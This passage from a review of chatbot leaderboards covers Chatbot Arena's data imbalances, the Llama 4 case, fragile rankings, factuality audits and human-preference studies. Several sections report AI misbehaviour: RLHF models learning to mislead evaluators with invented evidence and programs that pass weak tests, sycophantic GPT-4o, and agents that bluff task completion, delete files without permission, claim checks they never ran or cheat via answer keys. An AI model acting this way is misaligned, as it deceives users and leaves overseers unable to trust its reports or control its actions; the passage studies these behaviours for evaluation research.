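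LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles in its own statistics, and that the study had undercounted them by leaving out models such as Llama and Gemma. Much of this dispute is about what "open" means, since the study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Neither figure changes the estimate that two companies received about 40% of the data.

The imbalance comes partly from how often the site shows each model. On their busiest days in the sample, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it favors high-scoring models regardless of which company made them. Extra battles make a model's score more precise but don't directly raise it, so the main concern is what a developer can learn from them.

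A developer that serves its own model to the site sees every prompt sent to that model. Under the policy of the time, a developer whose model ran on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from that model's battles. Developers can also collect more prompts by adding private versions of a model. When Cohere went from one private version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

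A developer with a large share of one month's Arena prompts knows some of the next month's test in advance, because some prompts recur. In a sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. LMArena's July 2025 filter for heavily repeated prompts has probably reduced this advantage.

Singh and colleagues also cite MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, as evidence of overfitting. The model whose Arena-Hard win rate more than doubled after training on Arena data scored 65.9% on MMLU, against 66.5% without that data. This suggests that the gain didn't extend to factual knowledge, but MMLU can't show whether the model became better at answering everyday requests from people other than Arena users.

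### What happens when models leave

By April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models contained only 47. The retirement rate was 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for fully open-source models. Some of this difference may be justified, since the policy allowed LMArena to retire a model once several others were better and no more expensive. LMArena accepted the complaint that it had retired models secretly and promised to mark retired models.

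A retired model keeps its score but is no longer compared with new models or tested on new kinds of prompt. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D was retired before the prompts shifted to the second task, its score still reflected the first, and the four models ranked in a different order than when D stayed throughout.

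Real models rarely differ as sharply as these invented ones, but the mix of prompts on the site does change. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A researcher who compares a new model with a starting model that left the site a year earlier is therefore comparing votes on different prompts. The Bradley-Terry model compares the two through shared opponents and assumes that the models' relative strengths stayed the same in the meantime. If retirements leave two groups of models with no battles between them, the votes can't determine how the groups compare.

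### The Llama 4 case

A model version tuned for Arena voters can rank much higher than the version released to the public, as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed in April 2025. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, quoted an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which ranked second. The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

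LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles for people to inspect. The Decoder describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. It still ranked fifth with style control on, so length and formatting probably explain only part of its advantage.

Neighbouring models often differ only marginally in score, as The Decoder cautions, so a fall of 30 places doesn't necessarily mean a large drop in score. The case also doesn't show which part of the tuning pleased voters, because Meta didn't publish a method that others could repeat.

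heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the platform's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". Meta had not said that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and announced an update to the rules, in a statement that Willison quotes.

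Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on benchmark questions, which is a separate accusation from entering a special version. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, had told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

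The 27 private versions all preceded the same release, so Meta had the opportunity to enter the one with the best score. Singh and colleagues never saw those scores, however, so their count does not show whether Meta did this.

### What the platform changed

LMArena first responded to the study by saying that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this doesn't stop a developer from testing dozens of versions and releasing whichever scores highest. The defence was also awkward because the leaderboard had recently displayed a score for a version of Llama 4 that differed from the public one. Willison wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of versions tested and all their scores.

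The platform has since adopted some of Singh and colleagues' five recommendations. The table compares the recommendations with LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as amended in mid-2025, and with the policies that replaced it, including Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026).

| Recommendation | Later policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted: developers receive the results privately and can withdraw a version |
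| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: developers may test several, as far as the system has room |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted: the policy sets no quotas |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly adopted: uncertainty raised a model's chances in September 2025, but by April 2026 the chances were "typically uniform", with adjustments |
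| List all retired models | Adopted from 15 June 2025 |

The company also introduced a warning label for scores based on private tests. In its April 2025 reply, it had promised to call a score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena labels a score "preliminary" whenever the votes date from before the model's release, and removes the label after "enough fresh votes", without giving a number. This addresses luck in the early votes, but not the advantage a developer gains by choosing among versions.

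Arena later adopted the rules that would most clearly have changed the Llama 4 case. By April 2026, developers who wanted a score at launch for a model available on the site before release had to confirm in writing that it was identical to the version they would release. The public release had to follow within two weeks. If the two versions turned out to differ, Arena would remove the model until it had evaluated the public one. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these conditions and still permits multiple private versions.

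The company said that from 1 July 2025 it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce the scores. But its policies from September 2025 onwards refer only to releasing "a fraction" of the data.

### How few votes decide first place

Even if every developer entered only one version, first place could depend on a handful of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Testing every possible set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contribute most, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model. The refit confirms any reversal they report, but the method can miss a smaller set that would also change the leader.

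In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes was enough to swap the first- and second-place models, which were preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 and January 2024. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

| Data | Results removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
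| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two removed votes, one of the previews lost to much weaker models, Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena Nous 7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote moves a score in proportion to how unexpected the result is. If a model should win 90% of its battles against an opponent, a loss lowers its score nine times as much as a win raises it.

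Even so, one vote has a tiny effect. For a model with about 5,000 battles, deleting one such loss would raise its score by roughly 0.16 points. If the previews had about that many battles, their scores must have been within about a third of a point of each other. With a lead of a third of a point, the leader would be expected to win 50.05% of direct battles, and the standard error of each score would be about 5 points. The two models were effectively tied, so ranking either one first was arbitrary.

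Reversing a small lead by removing chosen votes doesn't show that the votes were worthless or that large leads are equally fragile. With the same number of battles, a 25-point lead would take around 150 carefully chosen removals to reverse. That is still under 0.3% of all the votes, although the lead is more than three standard errors and would pass any ordinary significance test. Removing the votes that most support a lead is a much harsher test than checking whether the lead could be due to chance. It is informative if errors might all favour one model, for instance because a developer's supporters vote carelessly for its model, but carelessness spread evenly over the models wouldn't fall on just those 150 votes.

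Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because experts judged its answers and its designers chose the questions carefully. Expert judging can't be the whole explanation, since MT-Bench was also fairly robust with a language model as the judge. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings are more sensitive when scores are closer. MT-Bench has only six models, and the change at the top was from GPT-4 to Claude v1, so a wider gap between first and second place could account for much of the difference. A benchmark can be robust in this way and still be useless for comparing training methods, since MT-Bench gave ten versions of Llama 3 8B nearly identical scores.

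The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior researcher, who reasonably says that when first place depends on two or three votes, nobody can assume the leader will consistently outperform the other models once people use it. The study also recommends asking voters how confident they are and filtering out uninformative prompts. These changes could reduce noise, but they would not produce a stable winner if two models were equally good. Arena's rank spreads, introduced in November 2025, handle this case better by showing that the models share a range of possible ranks. However, Huang and colleagues found that removing a few votes can also change ranks based on confidence intervals.

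People who deliberately cast dishonest votes can distort the top of the leaderboard too, and the platform's filters are partly meant to stop them.

### Who pays for the evaluations

In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies, some of which also compete on its leaderboard. On 29 June 2026, the company announced that its revenue had reached an annualised rate of $100 million. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reports that revenue had more than tripled since December, and that the chief executive describes it as consumption-based, meaning that customers pay for what they use rather than a fixed subscription.

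The market-research firm Sacra infers in *Revenue Tied to Lab Testing Cycles* that Arena earns more when laboratories run larger tests and compare more versions before a release. If so, the company has a financial reason to keep the practice that Singh and colleagues wanted to limit. In *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity*, Sacra also argues that laboratories increasingly have reason to tune unreleased models for Arena's voters, which could make the rankings a poorer guide to ordinary use. These are Sacra's inferences, and neither they nor the revenue figures are evidence that a paying customer has received a higher score.

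When LMArena became a company in May 2025, it pledged to keep its evaluations "rigorous, neutral, and community-driven". It has defended private testing, saying that developers and the public both benefit when early feedback helps a developer find its best model. The company points to its open-source ranking code as a safeguard. Outsiders can use the code to check the ranking calculations on any votes the company releases, but the code doesn't show how many versions a developer tried first. Developers could publish that number, and so could researchers who cite an Arena score as evidence for a training method.

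## Evidence on what human votes miss

An automatic benchmark that predicted every Chatbot Arena vote correctly would still miss whatever the voters miss, including factual errors and answers that please people but aren't good for them.

### Arena's factuality audit

In July 2026, Arena published an audit of the claims that models make in real battles. It sampled battles at random, split each answer into single claims and kept those that could be checked on the web, such as the president's age, but not opinions, such as how well the president is doing. AI search agents then looked up each claim online and estimated the probability that it was true. Arena adjusted these probabilities using a dataset of claims with verified labels.

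The audit covered ordinary chat (Text Arena) and chats in which the models can search the web (Search Arena):

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Battles with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

At the Text Arena rates, three answers contain about two false claims on average. If errors fell on claims at random, half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one error. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Some of the errors are also trivial. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the checking as "very pedantic".

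Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factuality and human preference. More worryingly, a developer's preference scores can keep rising without its models becoming more factual. Scores have climbed at nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's flagship models have also become steadily more factual. Google's and Anthropic's have stayed at roughly the same level of factuality for the past year.

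#### How the combined ranking works

Arena uses the audit in an optional ranking that fits one Bradley-Terry strength per model to the votes and the factuality results together. Apart from a small penalty that stabilises the fit, the strengths minimise

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

where $L_{\text{votes}}$ is the usual loss for votes, $L_{\text{facts}}$ is the same kind of loss for factuality, and $w$ is the weight on factuality. Let $\bar{p}_A$ and $\bar{p}_B$ be the average truth probabilities of the claims in answers $A$ and $B$. The factuality result for answer $A$ is then

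$$\sigma\left(\frac{\bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B}{T}\right)$$

Arena sets $T$ so that these results vary as much as the votes do. If $T$ were 0.1, an answer averaging 95% would get 0.73 of a win against one averaging 85%.

Accuracy has a default weight of 25%. Arena says this is enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while still respecting what people prefer. Visitors can switch the ranking on but can't change the weight. Arena chose 25% based on its judgement of how much accuracy should count, not on an experiment with users.

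As the weight on factuality increases, the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or stay level, while those of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. Scores fall sharply for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1. They also fall for most open models, but not for Mistral Medium 3.5 or a preview of Tencent's Hy3.

Most of the models that voters rank highest lose points, but this doesn't show that they are especially inaccurate, because the leaders on one measure are usually closer to average on another that is only weakly related to it. The differences between developers are more informative, since GPT models near the top mostly didn't lose points.

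#### What the audit can't settle

Arena's rules favour caution when only one answer makes checkable claims. If the claims are true overall, the battle counts as a tie. If they are false overall, the answer that makes them loses. A model that gives accurate information therefore gains nothing against one that gives none, and it risks a loss. Arena relies on the votes to penalise empty answers.

The score also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong publication date counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. An answer with a single true claim scores higher than an answer with nine true claims and one false one, although many readers would find the second more useful.

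The checking is automated, and Arena doesn't report in its announcement how often the search agents are wrong. If the agents run on one developer's model, they might accept that model's misconceptions more readily than those of competing models. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. That may be true, but the ranking still replaces part of the human vote with an AI system's judgment.

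### Confident wording and factual errors

Votes track accuracy only loosely, partly because people find factual errors harder to spot than other faults. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark 900 texts for ten kinds of error and a separate group rate the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models.

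Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating the most. Making factual errors or misrepresenting information from the prompt lowered it much less. The crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 compared with 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Noisy error labels make the effect of errors on the ratings look smaller, so people may care about accuracy more than these results suggest. But an error can't affect a vote if the voter doesn't notice it.

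In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers excluded refusals, so those don't explain the result.

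Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. This could mean that confident wording raises ratings, or that better answers also sound more confident. The researchers who designed the experiment also supplied the "expert" labels, which they acknowledge aren't strictly unbiased. Still, they used instructions to change the tone, which makes the link between tone and missed errors more convincing than a correlation alone would.

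This matters for preference training because it can be easier to train a model to sound confident than to teach it new facts. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

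### Training that raises approval without correctness

If a model makes an error in a share $e$ of its answers, and people notice a share $d$ of those errors, they see errors in a share $e \times d$ of the answers. For example, if 20% of answers contain an error and people notice 30% of those errors, they see errors in 6% of answers. Halving the errors would bring this down to 3%, but so would making the errors half as noticeable, and no one could tell from votes alone which had happened.

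Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training can make errors less noticeable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer two-option questions about long stories and argue for its answers. One version used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and another used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. They also trained a model to write programs, rewarding it when a program passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

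Paid evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct decisions. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose in all of them:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
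|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In programming, evaluators caught about 70% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 52% of those it wrote afterwards. The trained model would have appeared to them to make about 26% fewer mistakes on these problems, even though the number of mistakes had not changed.

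After training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read but passed all the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly instead, the model was correct more often and misled people far less often.

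The story task was close to impossible to judge in the three minutes allowed. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, so finishing one in that time would mean reading well over 1,000 words a minute. Even before training, evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

#### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found larger problems in the code. During training, the story model saw only the beginning of each story, and the reward model saw no story at all. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The trained model could hardly become more accurate under these conditions, but it could still learn to argue persuasively. In the reruns, it gave the same letter, either A or B, on about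 98% of questions.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with full stories and a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the shortened stories back but kept their other changes, accuracy was near chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. But even with the shortened stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original decline also depended on the model or the prompt.

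The replication covered one of the three experiments and didn't include human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether people would find the corrected model's remaining errors harder to spot. The programming prompts were also shortened, but only in about a third of cases, and nobody reran that experiment. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information intentionally, because human evaluators also work with limited information. Their critics object that the original paper never mentioned this choice.

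Both sides' arguments partly apply to Chatbot Arena. A visitor who asks a question without knowing the answer is in a similar position to a reward model without access to the story. But a model can often give the correct answer and win the vote that way. The original experiment is most relevant when the model can't give the correct answer and the voter can't check it. For ordinary preference training, its numbers are probably too high. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems that optimised for user feedback.

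### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Its responses aimed to please users even when that meant validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had looked good on the company's usual measures. Offline tests were generally positive, and the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers side by side, and how they used the product. A choice between two answers is very similar to a Chatbot Arena vote, so this signal failed in a setting close to the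 one that alignment papers rely on.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company's release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI chose to follow the positive measurements over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI had also used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, as a new reward signal. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user reproduced the statement in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum.

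A person may reasonably prefer a single flattering answer to a colder one, but the harm comes from hearing the same agreement about every plan and grievance for weeks. Chatbot Arena is even less likely than OpenAI's test to detect this harm, because most of its conversations end after one or two turns.

In its own account, OpenAI gives no figures for how much users preferred the update and doesn't separate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes. We therefore can't infer from the episode how often training on approval produces sycophancy, but it shows that a model can pass a preference test with real users and still be bad enough for its developer to withdraw it within days.

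OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the model does well in user comparisons.

### Whose preferences the votes record

Even voters who judge well may want different things. A single score hides these differences and depends on who votes. Suppose a new method wins 55% of comparisons judged by people under 35 and 47% of those judged by everyone else. It wins 53.4% of all votes if 80% of voters are under 35, but loses overall if fewer than 37.5% are.

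*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) studied such differences with 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated up to four models' answers to each opening prompt. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa.

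Some of this movement is probably noise. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people were unstable, and splitting 1,500 participants by region leaves small groups. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where people could ask anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

The PRISM ranking also differed from one that Kirk and colleagues calculated from Chatbot Arena's data with the same method. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr 7B did better. PRISM had different participants, and its prompts leaned towards values and controversy instead of coding and other tasks. It also asked models to keep their answers to 50 words. Any of these could explain the difference.

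Even when offered the most popular model, most people would prefer a different one. In the representative US sample, the model that people chose most often would be the favourite only 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

A larger study offers stronger evidence that preferences differ by age. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduced HUMAINE, a ranking based on comparisons by 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models for at least three turns before comparing them. The researchers adjusted the results to match census data.

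Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain, the corresponding ranks were second and tenth. Across all 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Random error would affect all three comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain why the age differences were about twice as large. However, many lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate, so a shift of a few places may reflect only a small difference in preference.

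Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with an estimated 95.6% chance of being the best, and also ranked first among older participants in both countries. A large enough lead can therefore hold when the voters change. The small leads in alignment papers are much more vulnerable to such a change, especially since Chatbot Arena's visitors choose to take part and nobody weights their votes to match a population.

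HUMAINE also asked people to compare models on specific qualities. They judged the models tied overall in only 10% of comparisons, but tied on trust, ethics and safety in 65%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe or that ordinary conversations rarely test these qualities. In either case, an overall vote provides little evidence about safety. The researchers have their own interest to declare, since all three work at Prolific, which recruited the participants.

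### What votes measure well

Votes still measure some things well. The person who wrote a prompt usually knows best what they wanted, and can tell whether an answer addressed it clearly, in a helpful tone and at the right level of detail. An answer key can't be used to judge a difficult message to a friend, or the discussions of religion and abortion in PRISM, where people disagree about what a good answer would be.

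Accuracy alone would be a worse standard than votes for many of these requests. Arena points out that a model can avoid all factual errors by refusing to say anything informative, and that voters vote against such answers.

Human ratings also reflect more kinds of fault than the evidence on factual errors might suggest. In Hosking and colleagues' study, six of the ten kinds of error lowered the overall rating, and the other four each appeared in fewer than 1% of answers. User feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem with GPT-4o within two days of the full release, after the smaller test had failed to reveal it.

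With better voting conditions, the answers people approve could more often be the correct ones. Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained annotators who have an incentive to be careful. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators still approved many wrong answers, even though they were experienced, had practised the task and were paid more for correct decisions. Evaluators also need enough time and access to the relevant sources, and visitors to a chat website rarely have reason to look for those sources before they vote.

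## Comparisons with other benchmarks and the case for a wider suite

Verifiable benchmarks can catch some of what judges and voters miss, because they check each answer using an answer key, a rule or a program. Scoring a model on both kinds of test before and after preference training shows whether its other abilities improved or declined as its chat scores rose.

### SOS-Bench

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) scored three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different public set of example answers, before and after DPO training on UltraFeedback. They used SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 items in all.

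| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score and lowered the knowledge score every time. The 95% interval on each knowledge score is about ±0.5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the losses. The intervals for instruction following are about ±3.5 points, so sampling error could explain the changes there. Safety rose by 5 points in the Magpie version and by about half a point in the other two.

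Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with any of the three measures. The before-and-after pairs don't support a claim that strong, because the version with by far the largest gain on Arena-Hard also gained the most in safety. The three starting models are better evidence. Magpie ranked first on Arena-Hard, UltraChat second and Tulu-SFT-Mix last. Their order was reversed on both safety and instruction following, so a team that chose its fine-tuning data by Arena-Hard score would have picked the least safe of the three.

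The experiment used one set of preference data and models of one size. Some other preference methods, notably ORPO, did better than DPO, but none matched its starting model on every measure.

Feuer and colleagues also compared the published scores of eight leading models on Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena with their scores on two collections of questions with known answers, Abacus AI's LiveBench and Stanford's HELM. They used Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

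| | Arena-Hard | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| HELM | 0.40 | 0.68 |

The correlation was 0.94 between LiveBench and HELM, and 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena. The two kinds of benchmark therefore seem to measure partly different things, and people's votes agreed with the answer keys somewhat better than the judge's verdicts did. But the comparison covers only eight models, so the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.40 is wide, from about -0.4 to 0.9.

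These results are compatible with IFEval's correlation of about 0.9 with human votes, because that figure came from 23 models of widely different ability. Three fine-tuned versions of one 8-billion-parameter model have nearly the same underlying ability, so differences in style can decide their ranking.

#### Planted errors

Feuer and colleagues also tested directly how much accuracy affects a judge's verdicts. They changed all the answers the Magpie version gave after DPO in the same way, then had GPT-4o mini judge them again on Arena-Hard's prompts.

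| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a sarcastic tone runs through a whole answer while a wrong fact may take up one line. GPT-4o mini is also a cheaper judge than the standard one and may miss more errors. Even so, if a score falls by only 13% when every answer contains a new error, a gain of a few points can't show that a method makes answers more accurate.

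Although most Arena-Hard prompts are technical, a high score is not specifically a sign of technical skill. When Feuer and colleagues replaced the prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking of models barely changed.

### When other scores rise too

Gains in chat are sometimes part of a broader improvement. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares DPO with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model to earn high scores from a separate reward model. Both methods used the same starting models and preference data. On average, PPO scored higher than DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, 1.3 in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety. With some data, such as answers from Stack Exchange, PPO improved on the starting model but DPO did not.

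But truthfulness was 2.5 points lower with PPO. PPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 was a good guide to three other abilities but not to truthfulness, and nobody could have told from the AlpacaEval 2 scores which abilities they would predict.

In other cases, training changes only the chat benchmark score. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Chatbot Arena's data more than doubled a model's Arena-Hard score but left its MMLU score about the same.

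Method papers often include tests of knowledge and reasoning, but readers can easily overlook the results. Meng and colleagues tested their models on the tasks in Hugging Face's Open Leaderboard but put the details in an appendix, while the abstract and main results cover only chat benchmarks. They had a specific reason to check for damage, because SimPO has no frozen copy of the model to hold it near its starting point. They acknowledge that without one, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. They saw no such collapse with proper tuning, and credit a small learning rate, varied training data and the models' resistance to forgetting.

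### Tests of models that act

All the tests so far score what a model writes. Agents, which are models that also use tools such as a command line or a web browser to carry out a task, are harder to test with a fixed set of questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Computer Agent Arena* that fixed benchmarks for agents that operate a computer cover few domains, are prone to leaking into training data, and differ substantially from what users do. They offer a platform for comparing agents head to head instead.

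#### Agent Arena

Arena launched its own agent leaderboard, Agent Arena, in June 2026. It doesn't collect votes between two answers. A visitor gives one agent a real task, the site picks the model at random, and Arena (2026) records five signals:

1. whether the user finally marks the task a success
2. whether the user praises the agent more often than they complain
3. whether the agent's fix satisfies a user who has corrected it
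4. how many commands the agent needs to recover from a failed one
5. whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, since otherwise people with difficult tasks might choose stronger models and make those models look worse. If $Y$ is a session's result on one signal and there are $K$ models, the effect of using model $m$ is

$$\tau_m = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[Y \mid k]$$

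The original leaderboard averaged these effects over the five signals. On 13 August, when the leaderboard covered 49 models, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% and $1.78 per task.

The tasks are far longer than the prompts in AlpacaEval 2. About a third of recent sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input. In one week, users set 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code and 10.8% involved research.

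Arena revised the method in November and now publishes several indexes. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the next model by 107 points. On task completion, one of the signals behind that index, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2, 1,346 to 1,338, and its median cost per task is about a quarter of Fable 5.2's. Someone who mainly wants tasks finished would learn more from the task-completion score than from the index.

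The result can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness on coding, the harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar. A comparison of two training methods on agent tasks should use the same harness for both.

#### The Alignment Index

A user may approve a task because the agent claims to have finished it. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a request undone but present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". The Arena Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, measures such behaviour in 90,000 real sessions with 27 models. Arena says the index covers unauthorised actions, false attribution (presumably crediting something to the wrong source) and deceptive completion.

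In its summary, Arena names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and says alignment is improving from one generation of models to the next. It adds that even frontier models have deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran.

CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives a different picture of Grok's developer. It measures how often agents take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest, and 78% for an unspecified version of Grok. This result and the earlier one could both be right, even for the same version of Grok, because ordinary users rarely leave an answer key within an agent's reach. A paper would need to say which kind of honesty its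 method improved.

CheatBench also exposes a weakness of agent tests that score only the final result, since they can count a successful shortcut as a success.

#### Dangerous requests

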